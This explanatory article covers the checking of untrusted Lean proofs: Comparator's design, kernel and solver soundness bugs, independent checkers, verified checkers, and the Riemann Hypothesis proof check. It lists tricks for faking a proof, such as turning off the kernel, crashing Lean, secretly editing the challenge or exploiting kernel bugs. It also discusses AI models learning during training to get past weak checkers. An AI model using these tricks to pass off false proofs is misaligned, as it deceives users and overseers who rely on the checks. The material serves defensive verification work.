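*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, from the security company Trail of Bits (September 2026), presents a tiny Lean file that appears to prove the theorem, complete with blue check marks. The file exploits a low-level function that cuts a piece out of a string. If a program requests a one-byte piece at an extremely large position, the function's logical definition gives the empty string, but its compiled version returned the whole string. Lean could therefore prove by ordinary evaluation that the piece was empty and by native evaluation that it wasn't. Any statement follows from this contradiction, including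 Fermat's Last Theorem.

Trail of Bits stress that this is not a kernel soundness issue, and their axiom list supports this. It contains the three standard axioms and a fourth, false one that native evaluation added. The kernel correctly accepted a derivation from the false axiom. The failure was in the compiled code, which did not match the logic as native evaluation requires.

The axiom list also distinguishes this file from a serious proof of the same theorem. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* describes a proof that its Claude model wrote in about eleven days in August 2026, and reports that the proof uses only the three standard axioms and no "sorry". Trail of Bits put its length at 13 million lines. A user can tell from the axiom lists that the two proofs rest on different assumptions, without reading those lines, but a user who suspects tampering needs more than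 the list.

The Lean team merged a fix for a memory-safety error in the function about three hours after Trail of Bits reported the problem. A second fix, five days after the report, removed the mismatch between the definition and the compiled code. Trail of Bits say that all stable versions up to 4.33.1 are affected and that the patch is in the test version 4.34.0-rc1, which the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0-rc1 (2026-08-10)* dates to 10 August 2026. Stable users got both fixes on 14 September, according to the Reference's *Lean 4.34.0 (2026-09-14)*. Native evaluation still depends on every other replacement matching its definition.

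### Comparator, step by step

The fourth level is meant for checking proofs whose authors may attack the build itself. The Lean Language Reference calls it the "gold standard" and suggests it for proof marketplaces, competitions with large prizes and unaligned AI. This level uses Comparator, a tool that Henrik Böving wrote at the Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean. According to its documentation, *Comparator*, the tool's original purpose was to judge proofs written by language models in a series of mathematics competitions.

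The user first writes a challenge file, which states the theorem with "sorry" in place of a proof, and lists the permitted axioms. The producer supplies a solution file with the same statement and a real proof. Böving told Rute that the tool trusts the challenge and assumes that the solution may be "arbitrarily evil". It then works as follows:

1. **Build.** Comparator compiles both files in a sandbox, a confined process that can read the whole disk but can write to little more than the project's build directory. Code in the solution can run there without altering the rest of the system.
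2. **Export.** A separate program, also in a sandbox, reads the compiled files and writes out their definitions, statements and proof terms in a plain format. Lean's binary files contain memory pointers that a program follows blindly when it loads them, so an attacker could craft a file that takes over the program. Here the attacker would take over only the exporter, which can send data to Comparator but can't print the verdict.
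3. **Comparison of statements.** Comparator checks that the theorem's statement is identical in the two files, along with every definition that the statement uses, every definition that those use, and so on. A solution that has redefined "prime number" in a theorem about primes fails here.
4. **Axioms.** Comparator rejects the solution if the proof uses an axiom that the user did not permit.
5. **Replay.** The kernel checks the whole exported solution again, including the libraries it uses. The user can also have an independently written kernel check it.

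Böving said in 2025 that the last three steps took 176 lines of code. In the same discussion, Rute listed the tricks he knew of, and Böving explained how the design handles most of them.

| Trick | What stops it |
|---|---|
| Changing what the notation in the statement means | Comparison with the challenge |
| Turning off the kernel with a debugging option | Replay |
| Adding a fake theorem to Lean's records | Replay |
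| Crashing Lean so that the theorem never reaches the records and a checker finds nothing wrong | Comparator looks for the theorem in the exported solution and rejects the solution if it is missing |
| Exploiting native evaluation | The list of permitted axioms, unless the user has allowed it there |

Trail of Bits' file would therefore fail because of its fourth axiom. Axiom Math's *verify_proof*, the documentation of an online proof-checking service, explains how to permit axioms for native evaluation by a pattern in their names, but advises against doing so for untrusted code. An adversary could give a false axiom a name that fits the pattern.

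Comparator compares statements literally, so it may reject a solution whose statement means the same as the challenge's but is built differently. Böving also conceded in 2025 that a solution might alter a basic definition that the challenge never uses. According to the current documentation, Comparator now always compares the basic definitions that the kernel gives a special meaning, which closes part of this gap.

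### What Comparator still trusts

If Comparator accepts a solution, its documentation guarantees that the theorem has the same statement as in the challenge, uses no axioms beyond the permitted ones and passes the Lean kernel. This guarantee depends on six stated assumptions:

- The user controls or trusts everything the challenge imports, as well as the project's build settings.
- The user hasn't already compiled the solution or any other potentially hostile file, which might have changed the challenge.
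- The sandbox and export programs are installed where Comparator can find them.
- The sandbox works, and the solution does not exploit a bug to escape from it.
- The Lean kernel is correct or, if the user adds a second kernel, at least one of the two is.
- Comparator is not running with administrator rights.

The sandbox relies on the operating system and the hardware, so both are again part of the trusted computing base. The sandbox also has a known vulnerability, which the documentation's recommended command works around until Linux 7.1 fixes it. The assumption about the Lean kernel matters too, because the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* lists kernel errors that remain after the export step and could cause Comparator to give a wrong result. Comparator also can't check whether the challenge states what the user meant.

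The second assumption is awkward in practice. Rute (2025) asked other Lean users about this in *Does anyone use Comparator?*. Boris Alexeev, who had been using AI on open problems posed by Paul Erdős, replied that he spends a long time compiling parts of a solution before it is finished. Rute suggested keeping the challenge somewhere safe, such as an online repository, and running the final check on a fresh machine. He also thought that AI systems of the time could not carry out the attack in question, in which the solution's code secretly edits the challenge. That is no longer safe to assume, because according to the release notes for version 4.34.0, OpenAI's internal models found three ways to prove a falsehood in Lean, which is probably harder than editing a file.

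Some challenges also ask the producer to supply part of the statement. For example, a challenge might ask the producer to fill in an answer and prove that the Riemann hypothesis is true exactly when the answer is. The user expects "true" or "false", but a producer can fill in the Riemann hypothesis itself, which makes the proof trivial because every statement is equivalent to itself. Comparator accepts this, so its documentation requires a further check of every filled-in answer, possibly by a person.

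### The cost of the strict check

Böving reported that Comparator took 20 seconds on one processor core to check a recent proof of an Erdős problem. That is fast enough for a final verdict but slow for reinforcement learning, in which a model produces large batches of proofs and is rewarded for each one that passes. Expensive processors sit idle during the check. Axiom Math's service is faster because it assumes Lean behaves correctly while processing the submission, and its documentation directs users with adversarial code to slower tools that isolate the proof. In January 2026 Thomas Zhu told Rute that the developers of Seed-Prover, an AI system that writes Lean proofs, had not used Comparator for their benchmark results. They checked for errors, "sorry" warnings and non-standard axioms, and compared the final theorem with the original statement.

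Rute worries that weak checks during training may teach a model to cheat. A model that learns that its proof passed the tactics but failed the kernel could discover that turning off the kernel earns the reward. If this happened rarely, the developers might never notice. Rute proposed using a fast checker for training and the strict one for anything important. Böving was reluctant to add a fast mode to Comparator because people would no longer know what a pass meant. With two checkers, the strict one still protects the final theorem, but the model may have learned during training to get past the fast one.

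## Soundness bugs in proof checkers and solvers

A soundness bug is an error that lets a checker or solver confirm a false claim. Comparator's guarantee depends on the Lean kernel being correct, an assumption people now rely on heavily. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. A day later, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the communities around Lean and its main mathematics library, Mathlib, declared full confidence in the proof. Experts had vetted the statement, but nobody can read 17 million lines in a day, so their confidence in the proof came from Lean's kernel and several other checkers.

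### Why one proof of False is enough

Lean has a statement called False, which by definition has no proof. A proof of "False implies Q" is a function that turns any proof of False into a proof of Q. Such a function must define what it returns for each way of building a proof of False. There are no such ways, so the function needs no cases, and it exists for every statement Q. This is harmless as long as nobody can prove False. But if the kernel ever accepts a proof of False, anyone can apply the function to it and prove any statement.

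In ordinary logic, too, a system that proves both P and not-P can prove any statement Q. From P it follows that "P or Q" is true. Since not-P rules out P, Q must be true.

A soundness bug therefore affects the whole system, even if it is in a rarely used part of the logic. Ramana Kumar's false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, published in July 2026, exploited the kernel's handling of an unusual kind of type, although the conjecture is about whole numbers. An attacker could also put the proof of False in one lemma among thousands. The list of axioms looks the same as it does for a genuine proof, because a kernel that wrongly accepts False needs no extra axiom. In the short "proof" from Trail of Bits, by contrast, native evaluation left a fourth axiom in the list.

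Proofs that don't rely on a soundness bug in the kernel remain valid after someone finds the bug, and users can confirm this by rechecking the stored proofs with the corrected kernel. Until they do, the kernel's acceptance of a proof doesn't establish that the theorem is true if the proof's author might have known about the bug.

### A faulty logic or a faulty program

A checker that follows its logic's rules correctly can still accept a proof of False if the logic is inconsistent, meaning that its rules lead to a contradiction. Gottlob Frege's logic allowed the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. Bertrand Russell pointed out in 1902 that this set would be a member of itself exactly when it isn't. Per Martin-Löf's first type theory, an ancestor of the logics of Lean and Rocq, had a type of all types that contained itself, and Jean-Yves Girard showed that this also leads to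 a contradiction. Lean avoids the problem by arranging types in levels, with each type at a higher level than the things it contains.

A checker can also accept a proof of False because its code departs from a consistent logic, usually by leaving out a check. A programmer can add the missing check without invalidating legitimate proofs, whereas changing the rules of an inconsistent logic may invalidate some of them. A second checker without the same mistake will reject a proof that exploits a coding error, but if the logic itself is inconsistent, every correct checker for it will accept the bad proof.

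Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* (2024) addresses both dangers by formalizing Lean's type theory and proving that parts of a kernel written in Lean implement that theory. The work exposed one soundness bug, since fixed, before the verification was complete.

*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (De Moura, 2026) calls the bug behind the Collatz disproof "an implementation bug, not a hole in Lean's meta-theory". This was an expert's judgement, because Carneiro's machine-checked consistency proof did not yet cover inductive types, the part of the logic where the bug occurred. Breitner (2026) shares that judgement in *Riemann con leche*, describing the theory behind these types as plausible and the code for them as full of "hairy bookkeeping". Their case became stronger in October, when *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) announced a machine-checked consistency proof for another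 Lean kernel. That proof assumes that a version of set theory is consistent, and any consistency proof for a logic this strong needs some such assumption.

### Searching for proofs of False with AI

Searching for soundness bugs suits an AI agent well because no person has to judge whether a finding is real. If the kernel being tested accepts a proof of False without extra axioms, the agent has found a bug.

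In March 2026 Stérin had Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, spend about 72 hours searching several kernels for proofs of False, with expert hints. It found seven in Rocq and none in Lean's official kernel. It also found two in nanoda, Chris Bailey's Rust kernel for Lean's logic, and one in lean4lean, Carneiro's kernel for the same logic.

Stérin cautions that his hints for Rocq were more precise, so the counts can't be used to rank the systems. A precise hint can spare an agent most of the search, and nobody knows how many proofs it would have found in Lean with equally precise hints. The experiment does show that a model from early 2026 could turn expert suspicions into working exploits within days. The bugs in nanoda and lean4lean were almost certainly coding errors, because if Lean's logic had been at fault, the same proofs should have worked against the official kernel.

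An agent that finds a bug on request is less worrying than one that uses a bug to fake a proof it was supposed to write. Breitner wrote in December 2026 that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being explicitly asked to. This is only somewhat reassuring, because a successful exploit would look like an ordinary accepted proof until somebody rechecked it with a better kernel.

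### The Lean fixes of July and August 2026

Patrick Hulin found another soundness bug in Lean's official kernel with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and the Lean developers released a fix on 22 July 2026.

The bug was a missing check for free variables. To check a claim about every number *x*, a kernel replaces *x* with a placeholder, called a free variable, and checks the rest of the claim. It treats assumptions the same way. A finished declaration must not contain a free variable, because it would then depend on something nobody has supplied. Lean's kernel checked for this in definitions and theorems, but not in "opaque" declarations, whose values Lean hides from later proofs.

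According to the Lean (2026) release notes for version 4.32.1, a malicious program could use this gap to make the kernel accept any theorem, but only if it ran in the same process as the kernel. Such a program already has more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted, so the bug gave attackers no new capability. It did not affect Comparator, probably because free variables exist only while Lean is running and do not appear in exported proofs.

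The Lean (2026) release notes for version 4.33.0, dated 10 August, list twelve changes to the kernel and related code, including Hulin's fix. Five of them correct soundness bugs and a sixth corrects a possible one.

| What was wrong | Soundness bug? | Could it fool Comparator? |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque declarations could contain free variables | Yes | No |
| Other checks for free variables were missing | Possibly | No |
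| The module system, which controls what one file can see of another, had a flaw | Yes | No |
| A user's names could clash with names that the kernel makes up for nested types | Yes | No |
| The kernel did not check some arguments of nested types | Yes | Yes |
| The kernel failed to recognise some types that might be statements | Yes | Yes |

The bugs that could make Comparator accept an invalid proof matter most when the producer is untrusted, because they can still be exploited after the proof is exported. The export leaves out the attacker's program but keeps the expression that triggers the kernel bug. Users could protect themselves by also running an independent checker such as nanoda.

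The unchecked arguments caused the Collatz disproof. A user defines an inductive type by listing the ways to build its elements. A tree, for example, is a node with a list of smaller trees. This definition is "nested" because the type "tree" appears inside another type, "list". Lean's kernel handles it by making a copy of the list type with "tree" filled in, then treating the tree type and this copy as if the user had defined them together.

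Now suppose that the outer type takes a phantom parameter, which is an extra argument that none of its building rules mention. This argument disappeared when the kernel made the copy, and the kernel checked only the copy. An attacker could therefore pass an expression that breaks the typing rules as this argument and use it to prove False. People who write Lean in the normal way would not encounter the bug, because Lean checks these arguments before it calls the kernel. The attacker had to write a program that sent the definition to the kernel directly. De Moura reports that the Lean team pushed a fix an hour after receiving the bug report. The team released it in version 4.32.2 on 28 July (Lean, 2026).

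The bug about statements concerns the distinction between statements and data in Lean's logic. Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal, so it must prevent functions from reading data out of a proof. One proof of "some whole number exists" might use 0 as its example, and another might use 1. If a function could return the example, it would have to return the same number for both proofs, and 0 would equal 1. A kernel that misclassifies a statement as data may accept such a function.

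The other six changes correct no known soundness bug. Most of them add checks in case some other part of the kernel goes wrong.

### How much belongs in a kernel

Two of the five confirmed bugs concern nested types. Some proof assistants keep such types out of the kernel, and *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026) argues that Lean's trouble comes from putting them in. In the family of systems that includes Isabelle, a program outside the kernel constructs each new inductive type from simpler mathematical objects. It proves, rather than postulates, the type's properties, using the kernel's basic rules. If the program makes a mistake, the kernel rejects a step and the definition fails, but no false theorem results.

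Kernels of this kind can be very small. A Hacker News commenter discussing Paulson's post put HOL Light's kernel at about 500 lines in a single file. Lean's kernel has several thousand lines. A small kernel doesn't guarantee soundness either, and Paulson admits that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle and may find more.

The main reason to make a kernel larger is to let it compute. Mathematics and Computation's *Formal proofs are not just deduction steps* (2016) points out that traditional logic studies what people can prove in principle. Formal proofs made only of elementary deductions suit that purpose however long they are, but their length matters a great deal to someone who has to store and check them. In Lean, a calculation can be a single proof step that the kernel confirms by evaluating both sides, whereas in HOL Light, programs outside the kernel have to carry out almost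 every step as a separate deduction.

A kernel that evaluates recursive functions, which call themselves, has to make sure that they finish. If it accepted a function on whole numbers with the rule *f*(0) = *f*(0) + 1, subtracting *f*(0) from both sides would give 0 = 1, which proves False. Lean therefore builds recursion on inductive types, whose structure guarantees that each call works on something smaller, and its kernel contains rules for both recursion and inductive types.

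Commenters on Hacker News added that users of Rocq and Lean want to run the functions they reason about. One objected that systems like Isabelle can also turn definitions into programs, without evaluation in the kernel. Another argued that some part of every proof assistant has to do this work, whether or not it is called the kernel. That is true, but Paulson's point is that a mistake inside the kernel can make a false proof succeed, while a mistake outside it makes a proof fail.

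In August 2026, Breitner announced a tool that constructs any inductive type that Lean allows from five very basic ones. It also produces ordinary Lean proofs that the new type obeys the expected rules. Most of the kernel's rules for inductive types are therefore convenient but not logically necessary. However, moving inductive types out of the kernel would make proofs of long calculations much longer. The tool proves the rules as equations, which a proof has to cite each time it uses them, whereas the kernel applies its built-in rules automatically during evaluation.

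Paulson also complains that only systems that store proofs seem to need so much in the kernel. He says he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed, and he compares stored proofs to a spare car that you tow everywhere and that breaks down along with the first. But his evidence comes from a time when most authors were honest, and stored proofs are worth more when the producer is untrusted. His argument for deriving inductive types outside the kernel doesn't require giving up stored proofs, since a system with a small kernel can store them too, though they would be long. Lean's developers have revised its logic to make checkers easier to write, which partly answers his criticism.

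### Solvers without certificates

Even a large kernel is simple compared with a modern solver. Z3 and cvc5 are widely used solvers for formulas that mix logic with arithmetic and other kinds of data. To verify a program, a tool typically builds a formula whose solutions would be inputs that make the program misbehave, then uses the solver to check whether any exist. If the solver returns "unsatisfiable" (no solution exists) without a certificate, the user has to trust all the code that contributed to that answer, including every shortcut that makes the search fast.

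TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* describes how one such shortcut went wrong. TBTL develop NAVe, a tool that verifies zero-knowledge programs, which let someone prove that a computation is correct without revealing its private inputs. Blockchain systems that hold hundreds of millions of dollars rely on such programs. Their formulas often break a number into binary digits:

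*b*₀ + 2*b*₁ + 4*b*₂ + … = *C*

With *n* digits, the largest possible total is 2ⁿ − 1. If *C* is 2ⁿ or more, the equation has no solution, and cvc5 can stop searching. This is valid only if every *b* is 0 or 1, but the code compared *C* with 2ⁿ before it had confirmed that.

TBTL reduced the failure to the equation 2*w*₀ + *w*₁ = 4, where *w*₀ and *w*₁ can be any numbers in a very large range. One solution is *w*₀ = 2 and *w*₁ = 0. But cvc5 treated *w*₀ and *w*₁ as binary digits, which would make the left side at most 3, and reported that there was no solution. The repair moved six lines of code so that cvc5 makes the comparison after checking that the variables are binary digits. The cvc5 developers merged it on 27 February 2026.

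The effect resembles a proof of False. A single equation of this kind could lead cvc5 to report that a formula has no solution, whatever else the formula contains. A verification tool might then certify both a property of a program and its opposite. Users can partly guard against this by giving the solver only the description of the program's behaviour, without the question about misbehaviour. If the program can run at all, that description must have at least one solution, so an answer of "unsatisfiable" would reveal the error. This test takes little effort, but it misses errors that appear only when the question is included.

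A certificate would have exposed the mistake. The refutation would have needed a step establishing that *w*₀ is 0 or 1, and a checker would have rejected that step because nothing in the formula implies it. Philipp also found solver defects, so his design accepts an "unsatisfiable" answer only with a certificate.

TBTL found the cvc5 bug while testing ordinary programs, so an honest user could have received a wrong answer by accident. The nested-type bug in Lean, by contrast, required someone to bypass Lean's normal checks on purpose. A solver without certificates is therefore a risk even if the AI producing the programs makes only honest mistakes. An AI system that can submit many variants of a program until one passes will also tend to find the solver's errors, even if it isn't looking for them.

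### What bug counts can show

The number of bugs found in a system depends on how many exist and on how hard and where people looked. One Hacker News commenter claimed that Lean has had the most soundness bugs of any proof assistant, because of its advanced features. Bug counts could support a ranking of proof assistants only if people had searched them all equally hard. Breitner recalls that bugs in Lean's kernel were much discussed in the summer of 2026, so Lean may have had more people looking.

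A low bug count has the same problem. According to Breitner, people found very few soundness bugs in Lean for many years, then a burst of them in 2026 as AI models became good at the search. The nested-type bug had probably been in the official kernel for some time before anyone noticed it, since Carneiro's kernel, lean4lean, had the same bug in a part he had copied from the official one. The earlier low count reflected how little anyone had been able to search at least as much as it reflected the kernel's quality.

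Bug counts would be more informative if two groups searched the same kernel separately and compared their results. Suppose one group finds 6 bugs and the other finds 5, with 3 in common. The second group has found half of the first group's bugs, so it has perhaps found half of all the bugs, which would put the total at 10. Together the groups have found 8, which would leave about 2. Ecologists estimate animal populations this way. The method assumes that the searches are independent and that all the bugs are equally easy to find. Two AI models trained on similar code would probably miss the same bugs, which would make the estimate too low.

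Even a good estimate is not enough to judge the risk, which also depends on the producer. If the producer makes only honest mistakes, the main concern is how often ordinary work triggers a bug, and a kernel with several obscure bugs may be adequate. A saboteur needs only one bug that works against the user's actual procedure. For a user of Comparator, the two bugs on version 4.33.0's list that survive export were more dangerous than all the others combined.

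A count for the kernel also leaves out everything beneath and around it. The mismatch that Trail of Bits exploited was in compiled code outside the kernel. They found it while using GPT-5.6 to test a new code review method. De Moura expects that once a kernel has a machine-checked consistency proof, any remaining soundness bugs will most likely be in the compiler that translates it or in the code it runs on, such as the library for arithmetic on very large numbers.

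## Several checkers, and checkers that are themselves verified

A user who can't rule out an undiscovered bug in one kernel can run the same proof through a second kernel that other people wrote. De Moura argued for this in March 2026. Anyone can write a kernel that reads Lean's exported proofs, and a careful user accepts a proof only if several kernels do. He reasoned that an attacker would then need the same bug in every kernel.

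His example was an arithmetic bug that nanoda caught in 2022. Kernels usually do whole-number arithmetic in fast built-in code, because deriving a large product from the definition of multiplication would take too long. If that code gets one product wrong, the kernel accepts a false equation, and a proof of False follows. A second kernel with different arithmetic code gets a different answer and rejects the proof. The disagreement shows that one of the kernels has a bug, but not which one. This seems to be a case in which an independent checker caught an error that a kernel had missed, though Paulson said he knew of none.

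Lean's developers had relied on this argument from the beginning. *Lean4Lean* says they advertised simpler foundations and several external checkers as reasons Lean would avoid the soundness bugs that kept turning up in Rocq. Nobody reported a soundness bug in the kernel during the life of Lean 3, the previous version. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* now repeats the argument, describing a bug in one version of the kernel as "unlikely to be present in another". That may well be true, but a false proof can pass two kernels that have no bug in common.

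### The Collatz "disproof"

The Collatz conjecture is that repeatedly halving a positive whole number when it is even, and tripling it and adding one when it is odd, always leads to 1. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" produced with AI assistance. It contained no "sorry", and Lean accepted it. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False and reported the bug.

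Kumar's file also passed a week-old version of nanoda. According to De Moura's postmortem, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the two checkers had unrelated bugs. The official kernel did not check the phantom argument. nanoda did, but it mishandled projections. A projection takes one component out of a structure, such as the first half of a pair, and names the type of structure it expects. The old nanoda did not check that name. Kumar's file passed both checkers because its phantom argument contained an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted.

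| Kernel | Does it check the phantom argument? | Does it check the type name in a projection? | Verdict on the false proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official kernel before the fix | No | Yes | Accepts |
| nanoda before its fix | Yes | No | Accepts |
| nanoda after its fix | Yes | Yes | Rejects |

An attacker can't always combine bugs like this. If a file contains one exploit against the official kernel and a separate one against nanoda, each kernel rejects the exploit meant for the other, so the file passes neither. Kumar's proof worked because a single expression triggered both bugs. Bugs that leave something unchecked are especially useful here, since an attacker can fill the unchecked place with whatever another kernel wrongly accepts.

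De Moura's premise was therefore too strong. An exploit needs one proof that triggers a bug in every kernel, but the bugs can be different. De Moura maintains in his postmortem that independent kernels still help, because this exploit needed a bug in each of two programs, and that users need current versions of both. nanoda's developers had fixed their bug about a week before Gopinathan's report, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected Kumar's proof. Lean's release notes contain the same advice for anyone who must guard against malicious proofs, and include a promise to invest in more independent kernels.

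Nobody knows whether the AI model that helped Kumar had seen the public report of nanoda's bug. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the report. Breitner hypothesizes that both bugs were found in the same month because models had recently become strong enough to find them. If the model did use the report, then a producer can learn from every published fix how to attack users who haven't updated.

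lean4lean shared the official kernel's bug along with the code that Carneiro had copied, so a user who ran only those two would have had two programs in different languages and no protection at all.

### When failure rates multiply

Suppose that each of two checkers wrongly accepts one bad proof in a thousand. If their mistakes are random and independent, both accept the same bad proof with probability

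1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000.

A third checker would reduce this to one in a billion. This is the right kind of calculation for a producer that makes honest mistakes, although even then the assumption of independence is doubtful.

In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment that tested this assumption. Engineers hoped to make critical software reliable by having several teams write the same program and taking a majority vote of the outputs. Knight and Leveson had students at two universities separately write 27 versions of a missile-defence program from one specification, then ran every version on a million random inputs. Most versions were very reliable, and six never failed. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as independent failures would have produced. On a few inputs, eight versions failed.

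This happens because some inputs are harder than others. Let *q*(*x*) be the chance that a newly written checker wrongly accepts the bad proof *x*, and let *p* be the average of *q*(*x*) over all bad proofs. Two separately written checkers both accept *x* with probability *q*(*x*)², and the average of that is

*p*² + the variance of *q*.

The probability that both checkers miss a bad proof is *p*² only if all bad proofs are equally hard to catch. Suppose instead that every checker catches 99% of bad proofs, while the remaining 1% exploit a subtle rule that one programmer in ten gets wrong. Each checker still misses one bad proof in a thousand on average. But the probability that both miss the same one is 1/100 × 1/10 × 1/10, or one in ten thousand, which is a hundred times the one in a million that *p*² gives.

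Multiple checkers give less protection when the producer searches for a passing proof, even if their faults are perfectly independent. If the producer submits a million different bad proofs to the pair of checkers above, it has a 63% chance of getting at least one past both. The kernels are public, so the producer can also run them itself and use the results to guide its search. It might try about a thousand proofs to find one that the first checker accepts, keep the part that got past that checker, and vary the rest until the second checker accepts too. That takes about 2,000 attempts instead of a million. With five checkers, it would take about 5,000 attempts instead of 10¹⁵.

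These figures assume that the producer can keep one exploit while it looks for the next, as in Kumar's proof. If the bugs can't be combined, the search is much harder. The user can also keep one checker private and run it only after the producer has submitted its final proof. The producer can't search for exploits in a program it has never seen, but the private checker may still get the same subtle rules wrong as the public ones.

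### The Lean Kernel Arena

The Lean Kernel Arena, a website that tests proof checkers for Lean, provides some evidence on how often kernels share faults. In late November 2026 it listed 36 checkers, written in languages including C++, Rust, Haskell, COBOL and the typesetting language TeX. It runs each checker on 97 invalid proofs, 150 valid ones and 30 corner cases that a checker may accept or reject.

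Nine of the 36 checkers accept at least one invalid proof. Six of those nine accept the same invalid proof, which concerns the computation rules of nested types, even though the six are written in five programming languages. Independent failures would rarely cluster like this. Shared ancestry may partly explain it, since the six include pairs with names such as "nanoclo" and "nanoclo-fortran". Whatever the cause, the number of checkers or programming languages overstates how many independent checks the user gets.

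The official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean reject all 97 invalid proofs. Rejecting them is necessary but not very reassuring against an adversary, because the tests are mostly known tricks, and developers can download them and fix their checkers to pass. lean4lean also rejects seven valid proofs, which is inconvenient but not dangerous.

The arena also shows that running extra checkers takes little computing time. The official kernel checks Mathlib in about 34 minutes of processor time, nanoda in 16, and the fastest checker in just over one. A user who can run one checker can usually run several, and even checkers that are only partly independent catch mistakes that a single checker would miss.

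### Proving that a checker is sound

More checkers make an exploit harder to build, but they can't rule one out. Breitner, who works on Lean, wrote that the real fix was always a verified checker, one with a machine-checked proof that it never accepts a proof of a false statement.

Such a proof traditionally has three parts. The author first defines the logic mathematically, by stating exactly which expressions have which types. The author then proves that the checker's code accepts a proof only if the logic's rules allow it, which excludes coding errors like a forgotten check. Finally, the author proves that the logic itself is consistent, usually by interpreting each of its expressions as a set.

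By 2024 *Lean4Lean* had made progress on the first two parts, for a kernel fast enough to check all of Mathlib. Carneiro had given a consistency argument on paper in earlier work but had not finished formalising it. The verified parts did not include inductive types, which is how the phantom-parameter bug could survive in the kernel. In December 2026 Breitner reported a rumour that AI had since completed the missing theory, though nobody had published it.

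Breitner did not want to wait, so on 30 July 2026 he asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to build something less ambitious: a version of nanoda that would justify each of its steps in set theory. If the tool worked out that *e* has type *t*, it also had to prove that [*e*] is a member of [*t*], where [*e*] is the set-theoretic meaning of the Lean expression *e*. If it simplified *e* to *e*′, it had to prove that [*e*] = [*e*′]. False corresponds to the empty set, so to accept a proof of False, the tool would have to prove that the empty set has a member.

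He called this a verifying checker, as opposed to a verified one. It proves nothing about its own code, but it produces a justification for each proof it accepts, so a bug in the code could not lead to a false theorem. This required extra work. To apply a function to an argument, the tool had to show that the argument belongs to the function's domain, a step an ordinary kernel can skip because it has already checked the types. After a few weeks the tool could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but Breitner judged it too slow for practical use and abandoned it.

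He then created con-leche, a verified checker written in Lean. Its soundness proof covers every run in advance, so the checker doesn't have to justify each step separately. The Lean and Mathlib communities report machine-checked soundness proofs for con-leche and another checker, con-ron. Both proofs assume that set theory is consistent. They rule out flaws in Lean's logic, which comparing kernels would not reveal.

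Both checkers handle only part of what Lean allows. In the arena, each declines three invalid proofs and six valid ones and gives no wrong verdict on the rest. Declining is safe because it gives no verdict on the proof. It also means the author doesn't have to prove that the checker handles every rare feature correctly.

### What a verified checker still depends on

A checker's soundness proof must itself be checked. If con-leche's proof relied on a bug in Lean's kernel, Lean would accept the proof, and con-leche might still be unsound. Having con-leche check its own soundness proof would not help, because an unsound checker could accept that too. But there is only one such proof and it doesn't change, so people can take their time examining it with every kernel they have. One of the arena's test files is named after con-leche and presumably contains this proof, and 27 of the 36 checkers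 accept the file.

No amount of checking removes the need for some assumption about the logic. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system with enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. If Lean could prove, without further assumptions, that a checker for all of its logic never accepts a proof of False, it would prove its own consistency and therefore be inconsistent. This is why the guarantees for con-leche and con-ron are relative to set theory.

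The set theory in question is somewhat stronger than ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, because it adds infinitely many "inaccessible cardinals". These are infinite sizes so large that the usual operations on smaller sets never reach them, and they serve as models for Lean's levels of types. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Bresolin and Mamino recall that Lean's logic is consistent exactly when this set theory is. They also prove that any statement about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers is provable in Lean exactly when it is provable in this set theory.

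For some theorems, a proof guarantees truth as long as the system it is written in is consistent. The Riemann Hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that every whole number passes a certain numerical test. If some number failed the test, a calculation would show this, and that calculation could be written as a proof in any reasonable system of arithmetic. A system that also proved the hypothesis would then be inconsistent. So if the set theory is consistent, a valid Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis means that the hypothesis is true.

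The checker that people run also differs from the one they reason about. The soundness theorem for a Lean program concerns a mathematical function, but the computer runs compiled machine code on a processor that nobody has proved correct. If a verified checker depended on something like the mismatched string function that Trail of Bits exploited, its soundness theorem would still be true but might not describe the program that runs. Somebody could even have hidden a fault in the compiler.

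Diversity is more useful here than it was against kernel bugs. con-leche and lean4lean are both Lean programs, so they share Lean's compiler and its code for large numbers. nanoda is compiled with the Rust compiler instead. The arena also includes con-agua, a checker written in x86-64 assembly language, which needs hardly any compiler. A false proof would have to exploit both a fault in the machinery beneath con-leche and a bug in nanoda. As with Kumar's proof, this isn't impossible, but each requirement is now much harder to meet.

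### Checking 17 million lines

The first major test of these methods came on 20 November 2026, when Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as presenting the argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics", so even he could not vouch for all of it from his own understanding.

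Mathematicians and Lean users began checking the release at once. Sutherland (2026) kept a detailed log at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The release has five main theorems, including the Riemann Hypothesis and the analogous statement for a wider family of functions called Dirichlet L-functions. By 22:05 UTC on the day of the release, the log showed the following results.

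| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Compile all 175,187 modules | No errors |
| List the axioms behind the five theorems | Only the three standard ones |
| Compare the copy of Mathlib with the official one | All 8,322 files match byte for byte |
| Replay every module through Lean's kernel | All pass |
| lean4lean on every module | All pass, five of them after Sutherland raised a limit on the number of steps |
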